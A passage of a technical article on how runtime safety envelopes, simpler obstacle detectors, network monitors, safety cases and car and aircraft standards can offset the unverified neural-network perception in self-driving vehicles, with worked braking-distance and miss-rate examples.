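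The choice of controller seems to have mattered as well. The three controllers differ only in how they steer, but on the same roads and in the same weather, one accounts for nine of the 12 failures, another for three and the last for none. The theorem also assumes that a command that is safe in one state is safe in every less risky state. This is reasonable for braking but can fail for steering. If the car might be near either edge of its lane, a sharp turn away from the riskier edge could take it over the other, even when the true position is in the inferred set.

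## Can a runtime safety envelope make up for an unverified network?

A runtime safety envelope can protect a vehicle from an unverified perception network's mistakes only if it relies on measurements that don't share those mistakes. The envelope is a set of states within which a simpler, trusted mechanism can still keep the vehicle safe, and software enforces it while the vehicle moves. If that software uses the same object list as the planner, it won't account for a van missing from that list.

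### Handing over while there is still room

The standard design is Simplex, which Lui Sha of the University of Illinois described in a 2001 article about using simplicity to control complexity. An unverified, high-performance controller normally drives. A monitor checks the vehicle's state at short intervals and hands control to a trusted fallback before the vehicle leaves the envelope. After a series of workshops with the Swedish car industry, Borg, Englund and colleagues recommended a similar arrangement, the "safety cage", in *Safely Entering the Deep* (2019).

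Let $K$ be the set of recoverable states, from which the fallback can always keep the vehicle safe. In state $s$, the monitor lets the main controller act for one more step only if

$$f(s,u)\in K\quad\text{for every command } u \text{ that the controller could give.}$$

Otherwise the fallback takes over immediately, while the vehicle is still in $K$. The vehicle therefore never leaves $K$ under the main controller, and nobody has to prove anything about that controller, however large its networks are.

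For the car approaching the broken-down van, the fallback is to brake at 5 m/s² after a delay of half a second. At 20 m/s, $K$ contains every distance of 50 m or more. The monitor checks once per frame, so it has to act by 52 m, like the controller in the perception contract, or earlier if the car might be accelerating.

The proof fails if a wet road makes braking weaker than assumed, if an overloaded computer delays the switch to the fallback, or if the fallback has a bug. Engineers have established methods for all of these problems. The proof also fails if perception gives the monitor the wrong distance.

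### The safe distance behind another car

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, defines an envelope for road traffic. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. A car at speed $v_r$ behind another at speed $v_f$ must keep a distance of at least

$$d_{\min}=v_r\rho+\tfrac12a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_r}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_f},$$

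or zero if the result is negative. Here $\rho$ is the rear car's response time, $a$ is the hardest it might accelerate during that time, and $b_r$ is the braking it is sure to achieve afterwards. The last term is the front car's stopping distance if it brakes at $b_f$, the hardest braking the model allows for.

For the stationary van, $v_f$ is zero. With a response time of 0.5 s, braking of 5 m/s² and no acceleration, the formula gives 50 m. But an unverified planner might be accelerating the car when the monitor intervenes. At 2 m/s², the car could cover 10.25 m during the response time and reach 21 m/s, from which it needs another 44.1 m to stop, so the safe distance rises to 54.4 m. Behind a car that is also travelling at 20 m/s and brakes at no more than 8 m/s², the safe distance is 29.4 m, because the front car needs 25 m to stop.

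The proof assumes that the front car may brake harder than the rear one, so once their speeds are equal, the front car is slower until both stop. The gap is smallest either at the start or at the end, and the formula keeps it above zero at the end. This extends by induction to a whole drive, because whenever the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car must brake until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a program that checks such proofs, to prove that no collisions occur along the lane, and translates the model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof.

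The result depends on $b_f$. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 20 m, and the rear car could hit it at about 7 m/s. Setting $b_f$ to infinity would remove this risk, but the rear car would have to keep 54.4 m behind every vehicle, as if each were standing still. The Mobileye researchers say this would prevent a normal flow of traffic, and they want regulators to set the values.

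The rules are meant to keep a self-driving car from ever causing a crash, which is weaker than keeping it out of every crash. A car with traffic on every side can't stop its neighbours from hitting it. The model also lets a car make reasonable assumptions about what it can't see, including that the driver ahead is keeping a safe distance from whatever is in front. Suppose the car ahead swerves around the van with 10 m to spare. A car following 29.4 m behind has about 44 m left, counting 5 m for the length of the car that swerved, but needs 50 m to stop. It hits the van at about 7.5 m/s unless it can swerve too, even though it obeyed the rules throughout.

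### Why the envelope can miss the same van

RSS takes the distance and speed of each object as given. If the detector misses the van, the monitor has no distance to put into the formula, and the car drives on. If the network overestimates the distance by 20%, as in the earlier crash, the monitor intervenes too late.

One answer is to use several sensors. The RSS researchers call for at least two independent subsystems, each able to detect any object. They aim for one fatality per billion hours of driving, and calculate that independent subsystems would reduce the recorded driving needed to support that target from about a billion hours to about 100,000. As with the camera and the lidar, even a slight correlation between the subsystems' failures would invalidate the calculation.

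### A detector simple enough to analyse

Another answer is to replace the network, for obstacle detection only, with an algorithm whose failures engineers can predict. In *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) limit the task to what a car needs to avoid a collision. The car has to establish where an obstacle is, but not what kind of object it is. Underestimating the obstacle's distance is harmless for this purpose, and the car can miss an obstacle completely hidden behind another one as long as it stops for the nearer one.

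They analysed Depth Clustering, an existing lidar algorithm with no neural network. A spinning lidar has a vertical stack of lasers, so in each direction it records a column of points. The algorithm works up the column, calculating the slope from each point to the next. On flat ground the slope is about zero. When the slope changes by more than 10 degrees, the algorithm marks the point and everything above it in the column as an obstacle.

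Suppose two beams hit the vertical back of the van. The slope between consecutive points is zero on the road and 90 degrees on the van, and it may take an intermediate value between the last point on the road and the first on the van. The slope rises by 90 degrees in at most two steps, so at least one step is 45 degrees or more, which is well above the threshold. The algorithm therefore always detects an upright obstacle that two beams hit. It also detects one that a single beam hits if the line from the last ground point to the obstacle is steep enough.

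An engineer can turn this into a minimum obstacle height. The lidar on Waymo's cars has 64 beams spread over 20 degrees. If the beams were evenly spaced, neighbouring ones would be about 28 cm apart at 50 m, so two beams would hit any upright obstacle taller than about 55 cm. Using the real beam angles, Bansal and colleagues calculate a minimum height below 50 cm everywhere within the sensor's 75 m range. They extend the theorem to sloping obstacles, sloping roads, gaps under a vehicle and small range errors.

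The theorem has conditions that a person can understand and often check. Every beam must return a signal from the first solid thing it meets, which rules out thick fog, heavy dust and very absorbent or transparent surfaces. At 75 m the obstacle must be at least about 18 cm wide, or it could fit between two columns of points. At least one beam must hit the ground in front of the obstacle. The theorem covers only the step that separates obstacles from ground, so the later steps, which filter out noise and group points into objects, could still discard a real obstacle.

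Bansal and colleagues found no missed obstacles when they tested the algorithm on recorded drives. They chose 16 clear-weather scenes at random from Waymo's public data and counted 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision. An automatic check accepted 7,402 detections and flagged the other 163 as possible misses. After looking at the point clouds, the researchers attributed 153 of these to inaccurate labels and 10 to a single vehicle that the algorithm had split into two boxes in successive frames.

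The true miss rate could still be substantial. Without the manual review, the measured rate would be 2.2%, and the people testing the method judged the doubtful cases themselves. The 7,565 obstacles also include the same vehicles in many consecutive frames, so they are far from independent. If each of the 16 scenes counts as one trial, which is too pessimistic, finding no misses shows with 95% confidence only that the algorithm fails in fewer than about 17% of such scenes.

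### Braking for what the network missed

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) builds this detector into a car's software. Baidu's Apollo is the main driving system, and a safety layer compares its object list with the obstacles the lidar algorithm detects. If an obstacle is missing from Apollo's list and the car could hit it within its stopping time, the safety layer brakes. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) extends the design to air taxis.

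A second theorem gives the speed below which the car can always stop for a stationary obstacle that Apollo misses. If the lidar algorithm detects the obstacle at a distance $D$, after subtracting any safety margin, and the car brakes at $b$ after a delay $L$, the limit is

$$v_{\max}=\sqrt{(bL)^2+2bD}-bL.$$

In the paper's simulation, the limit was 17.71 m/s (64 km/h), with braking of 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 s. This corresponds to a detection range of only about 21 m, although the simulated lidar reaches 100 m. The lidar has 32 widely spaced beams, and the target was the back of a saloon car, 75 cm high. The assumed delay is also too short, since the paper's own timings add up to a worst case of 0.048 s for the safety layer. That delay lowers the limit to 17.4 m/s.

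The 2,400 simulations of a car approaching another vehicle included runs in which the other vehicle was deleted from Apollo's output. Below the speed limit, those runs ended no worse than runs in which the car braked from the start, so the only collisions were ones that braking could not have prevented. Above the limit, the car collided more often than it did with immediate braking.

The formula gives lower speeds for the car in the running example, which brakes at 5 m/s² after half a second. The ranges for haze and fog use the paper's rule of thumb that haze cuts a lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth.

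| Conditions | Detection range | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's lidar, clear air, obstacle at least 50 cm high | 75 m | 25 m/s |
| Simulated lidar, clear air, obstacle 75 cm high | 21 m | 12 m/s |
| Simulated lidar, haze, tall obstacle | 10 m | 8 m/s |
| Simulated lidar, dense fog | 1 m | no guarantee |

There is no guarantee in dense fog because the lidar's range is only 1 m and its lowest beam reaches the ground 3.9 m from the sensor, so it records no ground points. The car would have to use other sensors or stop. It would also need a reliable way to measure the fog, which Bansal and colleagues leave to other work.

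The guarantee covers obstacles that are standing still or moving away, but not a car crossing the road. It covers only obstacles that Apollo misses entirely. If Apollo detects a deer, the safety layer releases the brakes even if Apollo then drives into it, since hitting the deer may be better than swerving into another car. Bansal and colleagues list the 2018 crash in Tempe among the failures that motivate their design. But a check for missing objects might not have braked in that case, because Uber's software had detected the pedestrian early and then mispredicted her path.

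### Can a monitor recognise an image that the network will get wrong?

Engineers can monitor the network itself instead of adding a second detector. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of monitor. The first checks that the vehicle is within its operational design domain, for example that it isn't snowing. The second checks for inputs unlike the training data, such as a van lying on its side. The third is meant to predict the network's errors, even on ordinary images, for example when the network is about to miss a dark van in daylight. The paper applies these monitors to a network that finds the runway during landing.

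Much of the research is on detecting unfamiliar inputs, known as out-of-distribution detection. A typical monitor records the values of the network's neurons on the training images and raises an alarm when a new image produces values far from them. The reasoning is that networks do well on images like those they were trained on and badly on others.

Unfamiliarity is a poor proxy for error, as Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, show. A network can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one. In one of their examples, a network classifies 93.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly. When they brighten the images by a factor of two, it still gets 80.4% right. Suppose a monitor is perfect by the usual standard, so it flags every brightened image and no ordinary one. If half of the images are brightened, the accuracies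 they report imply the following results:

| Brightness factor | Network's accuracy on brightened images | Network's errors that the monitor catches | Alarms that are needless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.4% | 76% | 80% |
| 3 | 55.2% | 88% | 55% |
| 4 | 37.9% | 91% | 38% |

At a factor of two, four alarms in five reject a correct answer, and the monitor misses about a quarter of the network's errors because those errors occur on ordinary images. Guérin and colleagues tested six monitors on 54 combinations of network and unfamiliar data and found that excellent scores for detecting unfamiliar images can give a false impression of safety. The monitor with the best score is not necessarily the one that catches the most errors, so they recommend judging monitors by the network errors they catch. They also found that monitors improve if developers first remove the training images that the network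 gets wrong, since otherwise the monitor learns to treat those cases as normal.

Their experiments used image classifiers. Detectors are harder to monitor, and Dario and colleagues note that few methods exist for doing so. Many monitors score the network's confidence in each detection, but if the network misses the van, it produces no box to score. Some researchers have therefore trained separate networks to detect missed objects, including one for traffic signs, but these networks need verification as much as the detector does.

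Checks over time avoid some of these problems. Dario and colleagues describe a monitor that looks for boxes of an implausible size or position, labels that change from frame to frame, and objects that suddenly disappear. A van 60 m ahead can't vanish in a tenth of a second, so a monitor can treat it as still there. Such a check would probably have flagged the pedestrian in Tempe, whose label kept changing. The check can't catch a van that the detector has never reported, because an empty road in every frame is consistent. It also suits only a fairly steady detector, because one that misses the van in 60% of frames, independently each time, would trigger the check after most detections.

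False alarms limit how sensitive any of these monitors can be. At 10 frames a second, a monitor that raises an alarm on 1% of ordinary frames raises 360 false alarms an hour. If the alarms were independent and the monitor acted only on three in a row, it would act on a false alarm once every 28 hours. But false alarms, like misses, tend to come in runs, and the car travels 4 m closer to any obstacle while the monitor waits for two more frames.

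Dangerous misses are also rare, so even a good monitor will mostly be wrong when it intervenes. Suppose the network dangerously misses a vehicle on one approach in 100,000. A monitor that catches 90% of these misses and raises a false alarm on one approach in 1,000 will cause about 110 needless stops for every crash it prevents. The studies of the lidar detector do not report a false-alarm rate, but in one simulated drive past a vehicle in the next lane, the safety layer caused only a little extra braking.

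### Envelopes for aircraft

Aircraft taxiing has been a test case for runtime assurance as well as verification. In 2020, as part of DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, Darren Cofer and colleagues demonstrated a Simplex-like architecture around a neural network that steers an aircraft on the ground. The architecture combined several different monitors with safety-critical components generated by formal methods, and it kept the aircraft safe despite defects in the network. Although this shows that the switching works, a demonstration of this kind can't establish how often the monitors would miss a dangerous error.

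Mitra and colleagues describe two kinds of runtime check from Păsăreanu's work on taxiing. One analyses how the network responds to each image and filters out those on which it seems to misbehave. The other checks the network's estimates against the weakest assumption, the set of estimate sequences that keep the aircraft safe. That assumption normally refers to the aircraft's true position, which the monitor doesn't have, so the researchers derive a version that refers only to the estimates. In effect, the monitor calculates where the resulting commands would take the aircraft from its known starting position. This works only while the aircraft moves as the model predicts, without gusts or slipping tyres.

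The US Air Force has used an envelope of this general kind since 2014, when it began fitting its F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, mainly to save pilots who lose consciousness or become disoriented. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up. If that path comes too close to the ground, the system takes control and flies the manoeuvre. It waits until almost the last moment so that it doesn't interfere with pilots who are flying low on purpose.

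The F-16's system compares the aircraft's position, from its navigation equipment, with a stored map of the terrain, so it doesn't have to recognise the ground in an image. Engineers can check the map in advance, and it stays accurate because hills don't move. A car can use the same switching logic, but it can't rely on a stored map to detect obstacles such as a broken-down van. The terrain map doesn't show other aircraft either, so it can't help the F-16 avoid colliding with them.

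### What the fallback costs

A needless stop can cause a rear-end collision if someone is driving close behind. Suppose the safety layer brakes at 5 m/s² from 20 m/s for an obstacle that isn't there. A driver 15 m behind, also at 20 m/s, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. The cars collide 2.75 seconds after the first car starts braking, at a relative speed of 7.5 m/s. Under RSS, the rear driver is responsible because they followed too closely, but people can still be injured.

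The front car could in theory take the rear one into account. The RSS researchers considered a rule that would require the front car to accelerate when another approaches fast from behind, but rejected it because it could contradict the duty to brake for a car ahead. Their model treats each pair of vehicles separately and applies the strictest of the resulting limits. This keeps the computation and the proof simple. Comparing the risk of a collision in front with the risk of one behind would require an envelope that accounts for all the vehicles together.

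Stopping can also leave the vehicle somewhere unsafe, such as in a motorway lane or on a level crossing. The safety layer in *Perception Simplex* can only brake. Bansal and colleagues call this one of its main limitations and plan to let the layer use more of the main system's abilities. A fallback that could pull over would be safer in traffic, but it would need to find the road's edge and a gap between other vehicles, so it would depend on perception again.

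An envelope also protects only against the hazards in its model. A person lying in the road may be about 30 cm high, too low for the lidar theorem to guarantee detection at longer distances. A stop sign isn't an obstacle, so a car that misses one could enter a junction without violating an envelope that covers only stationary objects. The telephone pole that a Waymo car hit in 2024 was tall enough for a lidar to detect easily, and the software did detect it but underestimated the harm of hitting it. An envelope that braked for every solid object in the car's path, regardless of the main system's assessment, would have covered that case. It would also have stopped the car for overhanging branches and blowing cardboard, which human drivers routinely ignore.

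## What evidence do safety standards and regulators ask for?

Safety standards and regulators increasingly ask for a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the whole vehicle is acceptably safe. None of the main standards for cars or aircraft requires a formal proof about a perception network. A developer may offer one as evidence, but must then show how it supports the claim about the vehicle.

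A safety case is a tree of claims, with the claim about the vehicle at the top. Narrower claims support each broader one, and the lowest claims rest directly on evidence such as test results. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) adopt John Rushby's suggestion that every step between claims should be deductive, so that the lower claims logically imply the higher one. The argument then generalises from evidence only at the lowest level, where a reviewer can see it.

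These arguments tend to be incomplete where they deal with perception. Salay and colleagues cite a published template with sample claims that the vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles and that the detector YOLOv3 correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template doesn't show how the detection rate affects the crash rate.

### From missed frames to crashes

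Salay and colleagues fill the hole with a template of their own, ISCaP. It starts with a limit on the probability that a perception error causes a crash and divides that limit among dangerous situations, like a budget. For each situation, the probability is a product of three factors:

$$P(\text{situation})\times P(\text{error pattern}\mid\text{situation})\times P(\text{crash}\mid\text{situation and pattern}).$$

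An error pattern is a set of perception errors that could make the vehicle behave dangerously, such as missing the same object in many frames. The template then splits the middle factor by conditions that affect perception, such as rain or crowds, and relates it to the error rate in single frames.

Salay and colleagues' worked example is close to the case of the broken-down van. A car with a lidar detector that runs ten times a second approaches a stopped car at 40 km/h. Its tracker drops an object only after nine consecutive misses. Using physics and simulation, they calculated that the shortest dangerous interruption in braking lasts 0.48 s, or five frames. The approach lasts at most 55 frames, and the detector has to miss the stopped car in at least 14 of them (9 + 5) before a crash is possible.

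They measured the miss rate on recorded street scenes and used the upper end of a 99% confidence interval:

| Scene | Frames tested | Missed | Upper limit | Chance of 14 or more misses in 55 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 0.0012% |
| Crowded (more than 10 objects within 40 m) | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 0.21% |

At most 4.3% of scenes are crowded, so the weighted chance is about 0.01% per approach. Salay and colleagues assume that intersections are 500 m apart and that each has a stopped car, and they calculate a final bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷.

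That number is a probability per frame, so at ten frames a second and 40 km/h it allows one crash about every 5,000 km. The true rate could be much lower, because the calculation is deliberately pessimistic and counts every approach with 14 misses as a crash. Still, no regulator could accept a car based on this bound.

Most of the bound comes from a shortage of data on crowded scenes. These scenes contribute 89% of the bound, although the detector missed a slightly smaller share of cars in them than in ordinary scenes. If testers had collected 1,479 crowded frames and found the same miss rate, the bound would have been about one-ninth as large with no change to the detector. Testers could not have learned from an average detection score that they needed those frames.

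The calculation also assumes that misses are independent. Salay and colleagues concede that this fails for unusual cars, which the detector may miss in every frame. If one stopped car in 1,000 were invisible to the detector, the vehicle could crash on one approach in 1,000, ten times the bound, but the miss rate per frame would rise by only about 0.1 percentage points. Salay and colleagues say such cars need a separate formula, which they leave to future work. Engineers would need data from whole approaches to choose that formula.

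No one can be sure the list of dangerous situations is complete, either. Salay and colleagues suggest using a US catalogue of pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported crashes involving light vehicles. But human drivers caused those crashes, and software can fail in ways people don't. In Tempe, Uber's software disregarded where a pedestrian had just been when it changed its classification of her.

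### Where a proof would enter the argument

One claim in the template is that the approach can't end in a crash caused by perception unless the error pattern occurs. This corresponds to the correctness half of a perception contract, where the contract is "fewer than 14 misses". Salay and colleagues support this claim with physics and simulation and allow for a small error in the analysis. A formal proof about the controller and the vehicle's motion could replace that support, and current verification tools fit better here than anywhere else in the argument. The conformance half is the claim about how often the pattern occurs, which rests on test data.

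Other safety cases state the contract as a distance. Salay and colleagues describe a study that started from the requirement that a car stop for a crossing pedestrian, and derived from it that the detector must place pedestrians within 50 cm of their true position.

A robustness certificate belongs at the bottom of the tree, as evidence about errors in single frames. It is most relevant to a claim about attackers. Suppose a verifier proves that no small pixel change can hide the stopped car in 60% of a camera's test frames. To cover an attacker who can make such changes, the developer has to count the other 40% as misses. Even if those misses are independent, the chance of 14 or more in 55 frames is about 99%, so the safety case fails despite the valid certificates.

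A runtime monitor would reduce the third factor, the chance of a crash once the error pattern has occurred. Salay and colleagues set this factor to 1. If a separate safety layer stopped the car on 99% of the approaches where the main detector failed, the bound would fall from one approach in 10,000 to one in a million. Testers would have to measure the 99% only on those approaches, because whatever caused the detector to fail may also cause the safety layer to fail.

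### Standards for road vehicles

The established car-safety standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics and software. It grades each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and whether a driver could regain control, and requires stricter methods for higher grades. It lists formal verification among its methods for conventional software. But Borg and colleagues found in workshops with Swedish automotive experts that the standard largely conflicts with the nature of neural networks. Engineers can't review a network's weights line by line as they review source code, and tests that execute every line of the network's program reveal little about what the network has learned.

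ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, for example when a low sun blinds a camera. Developers have to look for the conditions that trigger such hazards and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Pavlitska and colleagues note that the standard doesn't explicitly mention deep neural networks, but they count machine learning weaknesses among the hazards it covers.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, has been described as the most comprehensive guidance on machine learning in cars. It directly addresses poor robustness, generalisation and explainability, and recommends measures such as redundancy, robustness testing and more varied training data. A robustness certificate could serve as a stronger robustness test, but the developer would still have to explain why the chosen radius matters on the road.

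UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, is built around a safety case, for which the developer chooses the evidence. According to *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, the case must cover the vehicle, its infrastructure and the developer's processes. Pavlitska and colleagues add that UL 4600 identifies vulnerability to adversarial inputs as a problem and requires a rigorous justification of each safety claim.

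This freedom lets a developer formally meet a standard with requirements that nobody can check. When Pavlitska and colleagues applied the ISO 26262 procedure to perception, one resulting safety goal was to ensure "reliable detection and classification of objects" in varied and unfamiliar scenes. Nobody can test or prove that a system meets this goal until someone specifies which objects it must detect, at what distance and how often. A requirement such as "fewer than 14 misses in 55 frames" specifies these details for one situation.

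### Standards for aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning in 2024. It covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, but not yet more autonomous ones. It centres on learning assurance, which is evidence about the data, the training process and the trained network, in place of the line-by-line evidence that aviation authorities expect for ordinary software. Applicants have to address how well the network generalises and whether it stays stable when its inputs change slightly. Formal methods are one way to do this.

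EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace explored that possibility in their 2023 report on formal methods for learning assurance (ForMuLA). Their example was a network that estimates the remaining useful life of a mechanical bearing from measurements of its condition. They examined its stability and its monotonicity, the requirement that worsening signs of damage should never lengthen the predicted life. An engineer can specify monotonicity here because each input has a physical meaning. A single camera pixel has no such meaning, so the example doesn't show that the approach would work for a network that detects runways.

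ASTM F3269, a standard practice last revised in 2021, uses runtime assurance to bound the behaviour of a complex function. Developers need strong evidence for the monitor, the switch and the backup function, but much less for the complex function itself.

SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE formed a joint group in 2019 to write ARP6983/ED-324, a common standard for certifying aeronautical products that use machine learning. It was still a draft in early 2025.

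### The United Nations regulation

In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. The rules consist of two legal instruments with the same technical content. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, including EU members and Japan, and those countries recognise one another's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation covers countries including the United States, China and Canada, and is a template that each may turn into national law.

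The binding regulation, No. 185, was not yet in force in early December 2026. According to a United Nations notice (2026), the Secretary-General received the text on 28 July, and countries have six months from notification to block it. UN News had expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but January 2027, the date a UN official gave in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, fits the notice much better.

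Manufacturers will have to show that their automated driving system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They need an audited safety management system, a safety case, credible testing and continued monitoring after sale. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) confirm that the rules rely on these more than on fixed tests with a pass mark. The draft rules' only requirement for perception was that the system detect and respond to whatever is relevant to driving. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft set no quantitative performance requirements and mandated no particular technology.

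A manufacturer may therefore submit a formal proof but doesn't have to. If it does, an authority can ask about the proof's assumptions. The rules already require manufacturers to show that their simulators are credible, and the same doubts about credibility apply to a learned image generator that replaces the camera in a closed-loop proof.

The lack of numbers leaves much to the assessor's judgement. One authority might accept an argument that assumes independent misses, while another might demand data from whole approaches. Under mutual recognition, approval from the more lenient authority would open the other markets too. A guidance document could narrow these differences by specifying what evidence to expect. It was still a draft in the spring and was due to return to the responsible working party in September, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document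 on Global Technical Regulation and UN* (2026).

The US position is less certain. US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and federal law requires safety standards to be specific and objective, which a safety case is not. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) invited views on how the global text might relate to future US rules, but Sidley's lawyers think the United States will almost certainly not copy that text into law. China told the UN working party that its national rules would build on the global text with more detailed provisions.

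The same UN forum's 2024 paper, GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles*, recommends that software updates involving AI not significantly change certified functions unless certification resumes. In the ISCaP template, a retrained detector changes only the error rates at the bottom of the tree, so engineers can rerun the tests and recalculate everything above, provided the new network doesn't fail in ways the old error patterns don't cover.

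### What developers publish

Developers publish far more about the structure of their safety cases than about the evidence. Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, released a general framework in 2021 that starts from the claim that its system is acceptably safe and divides that claim into narrower ones. Salay and colleagues found that even the narrowest claims are general, such as the claim that the "systems engineering process is appropriate for safety critical design". None of them specifies how well a particular perception component has to perform.

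The robotaxi operator Waymo described its approach in a 2023 paper, *Building a Credible Case for Safety*. The paper's top-level claim is the absence of unreasonable risk, close to the wording the UN rules now use. To support this claim, Waymo considers hazards from the vehicle's architecture, driving behaviour and operation in service. The evidence is mainly hazard analysis, simulation, track tests and road driving. Waymo separately publishes comparisons of its crash rates with those of human drivers. Neither company's published argument relies on a formal proof about a perception network.

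Crash rates are direct evidence of whether the whole vehicle is safe, and a robustness certificate can't replace them. But they are available only after the cars have driven, and they don't show which perception errors the vehicle can tolerate. A published contract specifying those errors, with the measured rate at which the perception system violates it, would let outsiders check that part of the safety argument without seeing the network's weights.
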